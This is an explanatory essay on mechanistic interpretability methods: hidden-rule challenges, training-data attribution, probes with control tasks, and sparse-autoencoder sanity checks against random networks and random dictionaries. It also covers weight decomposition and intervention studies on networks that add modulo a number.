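In the bracket study, the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describes a puzzle in which he hid the rule. He wrote a function that labels pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, and trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs. Other researchers then had to recover the function by studying the network. It starts a running total at zero and proceeds as follows:

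1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and the total is below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. For the pair (30, 20), the steps contribute 0, −2, −1 and 0, so the label is 0. For (30, 21), the first step contributes 3 and the total is zero, so the label is 1.

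The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out most of what it was doing, as they explain in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. To a good approximation, it returned 1 when two conditions both held:

a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

Here a, b, c and d are lists with one learned number for each possible value of x or y, and s and t are thresholds. This description matches 91.5% of the network's outputs. In a stricter test, they kept only whether each condition held and replaced the other details of the activations with values from other inputs. The network kept about 94% of its performance. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised the training data in compressed form and had never learned Casper's function.

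Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", because it explained the network without recovering the hidden function. He thought the network labelled points by interpolating from nearby ones. The network has learned the rule in the sense that its behaviour matches the hidden function on nearly all the pairs, but not in the sense that the best account of its internal workings includes that function.

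The form of the solution doesn't prove this on its own, since two lists could encode the first step exactly, with a(x) = −x² and b(y) = 200√y. The mistakes are better evidence. Casper reports that they occur only near the curved boundaries between labels. For each x, the label switches at an exact value of y, but the training data omit half the pairs and may not show where. A network that had found the formula would still get the switch right. The third step depends only on x, so dozens of examples with the same x can reveal its effect, and the network learned that part well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the function also has a straight boundary where the network apparently made fewer mistakes, and Casper says the pattern of mistakes remains unexplained.

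One small network can't support his broad conclusion that researchers should stop expecting networks to contain neat programs. Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Changing either input reverses the answer, so a network that copied the label of the most similar training example would get every held-out pattern wrong. Gray reports that 47 of 60 runs converged and that the best reached 100%. As with the brackets, some runs succeeded and others didn't, so the data alone don't determine whether a network finds the rule.

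### Taking sentences out of the training data

Nobody can list every rule that fits a natural-language training set, but researchers can find out which sentences a model's behaviour depends on by removing some and retraining. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus of about 100 million words contained 2,448 sentences with such a phrase, roughly 0.02% of all its sentences.

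A model passed a test item if it rated the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", above all four corrupted versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items. The researchers then removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" that they could find and trained new models, which still passed 47%.

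Their search might have missed some examples. To check whether this mattered, they replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions, such as "a five beautiful days", and trained models on the altered corpus. If a few hundred missed examples were enough to teach a pattern, these models should have done better on the scrambled version and worse on the real one. The results barely changed.

So the models were learning about these phrases from something else in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald removed several candidates in turn. Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing "the beautiful five days" and similar phrases had almost no effect, even though they look the most like the unseen construction. Models that lost a large amount of random text did better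 than those that lost the related phrases, so the drop wasn't just due to having less training text.

These causal findings about data rule out the idea that the models had merely memorised the construction, but they don't show what the models encode. A model might have one internal state for "several things treated as a unit" and use it for both "a few days" and "a beautiful five days". Or it might have many narrower patterns that overlap enough for it to rate the new phrase fairly highly. Removing the related phrases from the training data would make either model worse. The study also shows the effect of inductive bias. A 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous three, scored 0% after training on the full corpus, including all 2,448 examples.

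### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related phrases might matter. Training-data attribution starts from a behaviour and searches the corpus for the examples responsible. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one example were missing, without training a new model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimate as

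change in f ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

where f measures the behaviour and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the model's error on sentence i varies with its weights, and q does the same for the behaviour. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change.

Dai and colleagues applied this to 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon usually had little effect on the others, so the method hadn't just picked out generally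 useful sentences.

The influential sentences shared grammatical structure with the phenomenon more than they shared vocabulary. They met some of the structural conditions that define the phenomenon a median of 4.7 times as often as the random sentences did. This fits Misra and Mahowald's result and extends it to phenomena for which nobody had proposed a source. The largest losses were generally on phenomena that the models had not learned well to begin with, so they may be better evidence about fragile preferences than about established rules.

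The retraining matters because the estimates are unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does, and that scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. In the tile example, taking one red square out of a full box would change nothing because the others provide the same information, even though the red squares together are responsible for everything the network learned.

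Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether the examples rated most influential for a grammatical pattern or fact actually contain it. They removed all the sentences that contained it, trained models with and without those sentences, and checked whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. This is a problem for tracing where a fact came from, but it is what we would expect if models learn partly from indirect evidence.

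All these methods trace outputs. To learn how data shape a network's internal structure, researchers would have to trace an internal state instead, and some have started to. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the activations at a chosen layer in its attribution, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites work that traces interpretable units inside language models to their origins in training. If such methods prove reliable, they could connect a claim about the data to a claim about encoding. Researchers would still need independent evidence of what the unit represents, because the same sentences can produce a counting network or a nesting one.

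### Describing a model by its data

One can also skip the network's insides entirely and ask how far simple statistics of the training data match its predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules based on up to seven preceding tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule keeps some of these tokens, ignores others and allows any token in certain places. It then predicts the next token from the counts:

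R(t) = (times the pattern occurs followed by t) / (times the pattern occurs)

After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what followed those exact words, and another looks up what followed "the", any word, then "dog". The model's top choice matched that of the best-fitting rule for 79% of predictions on a collection of simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

For each prediction, Nguyen compared the model with hundreds of rules and picked the best-fitting one afterwards. For the stories, a single procedure fixed in advance, which uses the longest run of recent tokens that appears in the training data, agreed with the model 56.7% of the time. Choosing the best length after seeing the model's prediction raised agreement to 65.6%, and adding the more flexible rules raised it to 78%. Some of that last gain may reflect real structure in how the model treats its input, but some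 must come from having more rules to choose from. Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, since they don't predict which rule will fit next.

His comparison of five training runs, which differed only in the order of the data, is more informative about what the data settle. When the runs made similar predictions, some rule usually came close to all of them, even for sequences that were rare in the training data. No single rule could fit all the runs when they disagreed. The statistics of the corpus therefore seem to fix some predictions almost regardless of the run, while others depend partly on chance.

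Even a close match between a rule's predictions and the model's doesn't show what the network encodes. In one story, the model predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". The best rule, which looked up what follows "loved to" near the start of a sentence, also predicted "play". The model might have an internal state for those two words, or one for characters enjoying themselves, and in a collection of children's stories either would lead to "play".

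## Can an analysis mistake the data's structure for the network's?

The model's answer to "Roxy loved to" isn't enough to identify the internal state that produced it, so the natural next step is to look at the activations. But activations are computed from the inputs, so a pattern in the inputs can persist in the activations even if the network never uses it.

Suppose the colour network from the tile shop has a middle layer of two neurons, one copying the colour entry and the other copying the shape entry. The network still multiplies shape by zero, so the shape neuron has no effect on the output. If we run this network on the box of red squares and blue circles and record both neurons, they will always agree, though no part of the network compares them. They agree because every red tile in the box is a square and every blue tile is a circle.

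With two neurons, we can see this by reading the weights. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which patterns matter, and the most popular tools work from records of activations like this one. Someone who uses these tools may describe the data while believing they are describing the network.

### Features of the activations

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that people are likely to make this mistake whenever they break down one layer's activations in isolation. They expect the result to be "features of the activations, not features of the model". A feature here is a vehicle, such as a direction in activation space. The features of the activations are the parts that give the shortest description of a layer's activations. The features of the model are the parts that the network's later steps use. To make the second idea more precise, Apollo suggests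 drawing a graph with a node for each part and an arrow wherever one part helps to compute another. The model's features are then the parts that make the graph as simple as possible.

In one of Apollo's cases, a network has two inputs, x and y. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. For a simpler example, suppose that x² + y² = 1 for every input and that the network computes x + y. An analyst who studies the activations will notice the circle and can compress them very well by describing each input with one number, its angle, instead of two. But the network never computes an angle, and nothing in it depends on the circle. If we give it the point (2, 2), which is far off the circle, it still returns 4. Real data contain a vast number of such relationships, and a network of limited size can't use them all. Apollo concludes that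 fully understanding a network's activations could be harder than understanding the network.

Another case involves red and blue squares and circles. Suppose a network sees all four kinds of object, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Smith's example with nine combinations already showed that a sparse autoencoder might learn a direction for each combination. Apollo's version, which needs no extra room in the dictionary, shows why training pushes it that way:

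| Dictionary | Its four directions | Active for a red square |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | red, blue, square, circle | 2 |
| Combined | red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 1 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations, but training rewards an autoencoder for using few directions at a time, so it favours the combined one. Changing the size of this reward probably won't help, because the combined dictionary uses fewer directions whatever the size. An autoencoder could be designed to learn separate properties instead, but we couldn't tell whether that was right without already knowing how the later layers work.

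Apollo's last case shows where the missing information is. Ten neurons each compute hᵢ = max(0, aᵢx + bᵢ), and the next step adds them up with weights wᵢ to approximate x²:

Σ wᵢhᵢ ≈ x²

The activations have ten directions, but only the direction of the weights w affects the next step. Adding any list of numbers u with Σ wᵢuᵢ = 0 to the activations leaves the output the same. The activations still vary with x along the other nine directions, so those directions may look meaningful to someone who inspects examples. Finding the direction that affects the output requires looking at the weights applied to the activations, because the activations alone don't identify it.

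These thought experiments show that the mistake is possible, but not how often people make it. Apollo's one piece of evidence from practice is that the directions an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the dataset it was trained on, even when the network stays the same.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who use probes had worried about a related problem for years. An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a set of activations for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition every time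 it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
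| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably help.

The control can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher because probes can identify words more easily there. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify words will get many tags right by memorising each word's usual tag. Those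 correct tags depend on a regularity in English and on the word being in the input, and ELMo may have contributed very little.

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn the random tags, because the activations can't contain them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make the probe the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activations carry the word's identity, so low selectivity could mean that the probe memorises well or that the activations make words easy to tell apart.

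*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal probe for that task memorises each word's tag and ignores context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, which also reflects how hard the labels are to extract.

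Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. It says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong if "encodes" implies that the network uses the property. A control task changes the labels the probe predicts, not the network, so it can't distinguish a shape neuron that affects the score from one that the network multiplies by zero.

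### One neuron with several meanings

Analysts also interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs share. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model made by Google, in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset they used to inspect it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of how neurons can spuriously appear to encode a concept.

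A simple neuron can produce the illusion. Suppose its activation is red + square, where each entry is 1 or 0 as before. In a collection of red objects, the square ones activate it most, so "square" looks like the right label. In a collection of square objects, the red ones activate it most, and the label becomes "red". In the box of tiles, the label is "red square". Each label correctly summarizes the top examples in one collection but omits any property that all the objects in that collection share.

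Unlike the idle shape neuron, this one could be important to the network, and the analyst would be right that it does something but wrong about what it does. The artificial images that Olah and colleagues made for their curve detectors guard against this mistake because they vary one property at a time, instead of being limited to the combinations a dataset happens to contain.

### Networks with random weights

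A stricter check is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. This network serves as a null model, a comparison case that lacks the thing claimed. Its activations are still transformed data, so if the analysis gives the same result as it did on the trained network, that result isn't evidence of learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with three untrained versions of each: the model before its first training step, the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and the model with all its weights except the trained embeddings replaced in the same way. They trained autoencoders on the activations of all four versions at several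 depths.

They sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder and had a larger language model describe what activated each one. To score a description, they highlighted words in other passages, some that activated the direction and some that didn't, and had the language model use only the description to pick out the ones that did.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, so "dog" was never represented by the same numbers twice. Scores in this control were near chance, so the overlap wasn't simply due to lenient scoring. High scores therefore required inputs with consistent structure, but not a trained network.

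In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also mention a 2023 study in which such scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its meaningful units, such as words, are individually rare, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find that kind of structure.

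A little algebra shows how a random network could preserve this structure. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD, but z, the list of which directions are present, stays the same. If z records words, an autoencoder may be able to find the words in Wx as well as in x. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In toy experiments, a small random network with such steps sometimes produced outputs that looked more like a sparse sum than its inputs did. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve this structure or add to it.

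They did find a difference that the scores did not show. In the random networks, a typical direction responded to one word or a few specific words at every depth. In the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract properties. A direction that is active only for "Tuesday" is easy to describe and will score well in either kind of network. The score measures how well a short description fits, so it can be high whether or not training produced what is described.

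### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how active each direction is, and a decoder, which holds the directions themselves. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
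- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each direction are random, while the directions and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but the cosine of the angle between each one and its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments used 73,728 directions in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The soft-frozen baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, with a scoring method much like that of Heap and colleagues. The table gives results for three other tests, using one common type of autoencoder with about 160 directions active at a time.

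| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how closely the autoencoder rewrites the activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x is the original and x̂ the rewritten version. In sparse probing, a classifier has to identify something such as a person's profession or the language of a text from a single direction, and guessing would score 0.50. In causal editing, researchers change the values for "Paris" so that the model places it in Japan, while it should still say that people in Paris speak French.

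Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. They take the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. The 0.73 belongs to the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a good deal. If a direction's cosine with its starting point is 0.8, its cosine with a new direction at right angles to that starting point can be as high as √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma's activations used here typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to 0.55.

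The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching any particular true direction, but editing may only require it to get partway there. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score dropped only to 0.68, though even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the baselines came close but didn't quite match them. Still, the finding about probing and interpretability gives reason to doubt that a good score proves an autoencoder has found the network's own directions. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with "sentiment" or "French" by chance.

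In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was made by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some common and others very rare. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

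This shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong parts. How often this happens in language models is less clear, because 32 directions per dimension is a ratio researchers commonly choose for their dictionaries, and nobody has measured how many directions a real network represents. TopK's success on the artificial data also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one.

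The random network and the random dictionary test different claims. Suppose someone says a model has learned the concept of kindness because an autoencoder found a direction with the label "kind words" and a score of 0.9. A similar score from an untrained network would undermine the claim that the model learned the concept. A similar score from a nearly random dictionary would undermine the claim that the model uses this direction. The model may still have learned something, since its training may have separated kind words from other words so that even a random direction responds to them. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not judging autoencoders themselves.

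### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability research has a similar problem. They gave 300 film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, and a probe on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

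Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to test it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the explanation arises from random computation. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If p is small, the trained network's score is unlikely to come from its architecture and the data alone.

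Méloux and colleagues tried this with 20 random versions of BERT. On the film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although later layers came closer to being distinguishable. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers also tested whether a small Pythia model encodes where places are, this time keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything after them. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, but the trained model's final layers beat the random baseline.

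With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. The salmon example's lesson about multiple tests also applies here. BERT's base version has 12 layers, and a standard correction for 12 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which no layer could meet with fewer than 239 random networks.

The comparison with the salmon is also imperfect, because a random network responds to its inputs, whereas a dead fish doesn't respond to photographs. The fish's apparent activity was noise and would disappear with a proper correction. In a random network, the word "wonderful" in a review affects the activations consistently, so a probe can learn to use it, and more reviews would make that result more secure. Méloux and colleagues accept that a correction alone wouldn't solve their field's problem, and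 they call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar".

They trace the deeper problem to identifiability, the property that the evidence admits only one explanation of the kind sought. On their account, a researcher should specify three things in advance: which questions an explanation must answer about the network, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error

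L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

where q is a question, q(C) is the true answer for the network C on the chosen inputs, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and D measures the difference between the two. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

Suppose we ask only what the colour network returns for the tiles in the box. "It uses colour" and "it uses shape" both have zero error, so the task isn't identifiable. If we also ask about red circles, only "it uses colour" has zero error. Méloux and colleagues think that most common interpretability tasks aren't identifiable, and that researchers should report how uncertain they are, as they would in a clinical trial. Researchers would still have to choose which questions to ask, but the proposal would make their choice visible.

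### Random networks also compute

Heap and colleagues themselves raise one reply to the work with random networks, which is that these networks still compute something. A random network transforms its inputs, perhaps making their sparse structure more pronounced, and an autoencoder may describe this simple computation faithfully. If a direction in a random network responds to "Tuesday", the analyst who finds it has found a real property of that network.

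The reply is right, but it supports only the claim that the activations carry the word, not that the network learned to represent it. It also shows that the test against random networks can reject true claims. Suppose the score in the two-neuron version of the tile network depends only on shape, so the network uses the shape neuron. A probe reads shape from the middle layer perfectly, but it may do equally well when we replace the weights into that layer with random ones. The trained network then fails to beat the random networks, even though only the trained network uses shape. So when BERT fails to beat random networks on film reviews, we can conclude that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of learning, but not that BERT ignores whether a review is positive. The test can also accept false claims, since a trained network might carry much more information about a property than any random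 one and still not use it, as may have happened with the main-clause heads in the bracket researchers' English experiment.

### Looking at what the network does with its activations

Apollo suggested giving the analysis more information about the network. One can train autoencoders on several layers together, or choose directions by their effect on the final output. Another tool, the transcoder, approximates the step from one layer's activations to the next instead of describing one set of activations. Apollo doubted that any public method, in its basic form, handled all of Apollo's cases. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders and don't claim that their results apply to them.

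The most direct option is to break down the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about the size of AlexNet. Their method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece c responds to one direction in the incoming activations, V_c, and writes to one direction in the outgoing ones, U_c. For every input, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly unchanged when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed, and includes a search for combinations that change it. This should avoid the mistake with the idle shape neuron, because the weight from that neuron to the score is zero, which leaves no piece for the method to find.

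The method found 9,972 active pieces in the language model, of which about 205 were necessary for a typical word. The model's prediction error was 2.71 originally and 2.72 with all the pieces. When the researchers kept only the pieces identified as necessary, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had an error that high about a tenth of the way through training, so the description still misses a lot. By the same measure, autoencoders with 16 million directions did about as well on GPT-4, but they replaced only one layer, and the two models are too different for a close comparison.

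The pieces also held up only partly under deliberate damage. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the divergence between the model's altered and original predictions was 0.83. By 160 steps it had reached 25, and the predictions no longer resembled the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't desirable, but a divergence this large raises doubt about which pieces are really unnecessary.

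When each method was trained in its usual way, the weight pieces preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders, the main competitor, for a given number of active parts. The weight-based method no longer had a clear advantage when the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, although it was less prone to overfit the objective it trained on. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and describe this as a proof of concept. The pieces tend to respond to coherent kinds of input, but given the results with random networks, that alone is weak evidence that a piece reflects something the model learned. The removal tests are more relevant because they measure effects on the output.

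Even a perfect breakdown of the weights wouldn't show what the pieces are about. A reader of Apollo's argument pointed out that someone could know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it was safe, unless they knew what A and B were. To label a piece, an analyst has to look at the inputs that need it, so the label depends on the dataset. In the mixed tile network, a single piece with weights (0.5, 0.5) does the whole computation. The only tiles in the box that need it are red squares, but it also adds 0.5 to the score of a red circle or a blue square. An analyst who didn't look outside the box would miss this and could easily label the piece "red square".

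## Do interventions settle what the network encodes?

Recorded activations don't show which states a network uses, so researchers turn to interventions. Addition on a clock face is a good test of how much interventions can establish, because several complete procedures for it always give the same answers.

In addition modulo 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 = 2. One network might turn each number into an angle, with 72° for each unit, and add the angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

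score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)

and returns the answer with the highest score. For 3 + 4, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

A second network might store a table of all 25 sums, with one neuron for each pair of inputs. It also answers 2. The two networks give the same answer for every sum, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs.

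Suppose we now rotate the first network's internal angle for a by 72°. Every answer should go up by one, so 3 + 4 should give 3. The table gives us no reason to expect this, since it contains no angle to rotate. But a network that placed its inputs on a circle and then looked up the pair would also pass this test, because the rotation turns the angle for 3 into the angle for 4. A rotation of 36° is a harder test to pass by luck, because it puts a halfway between 3 and 4, where a table has no entry. The formula then gives 2 and 3 equal scores of 0.809.

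### Three kinds of intervention

Researchers ablate a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average, then compare the network's answers with its original ones. Worse answers show that the network depends on the component for those inputs, while unchanged answers show that it can produce them without the component. Ablation can also tell our two networks apart. Removing one neuron from the table should spoil one sum, whereas removing the angle for *a* should spoil nearly all of them.

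A component may contribute to a network's output even if removing it changes nothing, because another component may compensate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in language models and warns that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role.

A drop in performance can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. Removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by about as much as removing another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task. A researcher who ablates only one task's circuit may therefore mistake components that other tasks also use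 for a mechanism specific to that task.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation instead of removing it. Researchers run the network on one input, such as 1 + 4 modulo 5, and save an activation. They then run it on 3 + 4 and insert the saved activation in place of the original. If that activation supplies the first number, a, the answer should change from 2 to 0, because the network is now adding 1 and 4. If the answer stays at 2, this activation alone doesn't supply a. If it changes to 0, the activation affects the answer, but this doesn't show that the network stores a as an angle, since any code for the number 1 would have the same effect.

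*Causal abstraction* tests a whole procedure. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that several definitions go by this name, but the usual test takes four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a map that says which part of the network's activations holds each variable.
3. Take two inputs. Copy a variable's value from one run of the algorithm into the other, and copy the corresponding activations in the network.
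4. Check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same output.

The copying is called an interchange intervention, and the proportion of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. In a standard exercise, the network must decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The answer is no for "cat, cat, dog, fish", where only the first pair matches, and for "cat, dog, fish, fish", where only the second does. Suppose the algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. If we copy the result for the first pair from the second input into the run on the first, neither pair matches and the algorithm returns yes. If the network also switches to yes under the corresponding intervention, it has passed a demanding test, because it answered no to both original inputs. If it still outputs no, the combination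 of this algorithm and this map is wrong, though someone who likes the algorithm can always try another map.

### The network that added with angles

The best-known success of this approach came in 2023. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining its weights and activations, they concluded that it worked much like our first network. It turned each number into sines and cosines, combined them with the identities

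cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

and scored each answer by adding up cos w(a + b − c) for several values of w.

The network needs several values of w because one circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998. The network used five circles, with w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

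The researchers then checked this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its error much larger, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%. They also found ten directions in the activations of the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than guessing. These results rule out a network that stores each sum separately, since nothing about such a table would make it depend on five frequencies.

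The same measurements could track the network during training. By about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes, its error on those sums stayed flat and its answers to new ones were still poor, but removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed its performance on the training sums. The network was moving from one way of producing those answers to another, and this change was not visible in its accuracy. The memorised solution then disappeared, and accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

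### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that their network used angles at five frequencies. But removing a frequency would also disable a network that combined the same angles in a different way, and such networks exist. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which couldn't adjust how much weight each input received. Both put the numbers on circles.

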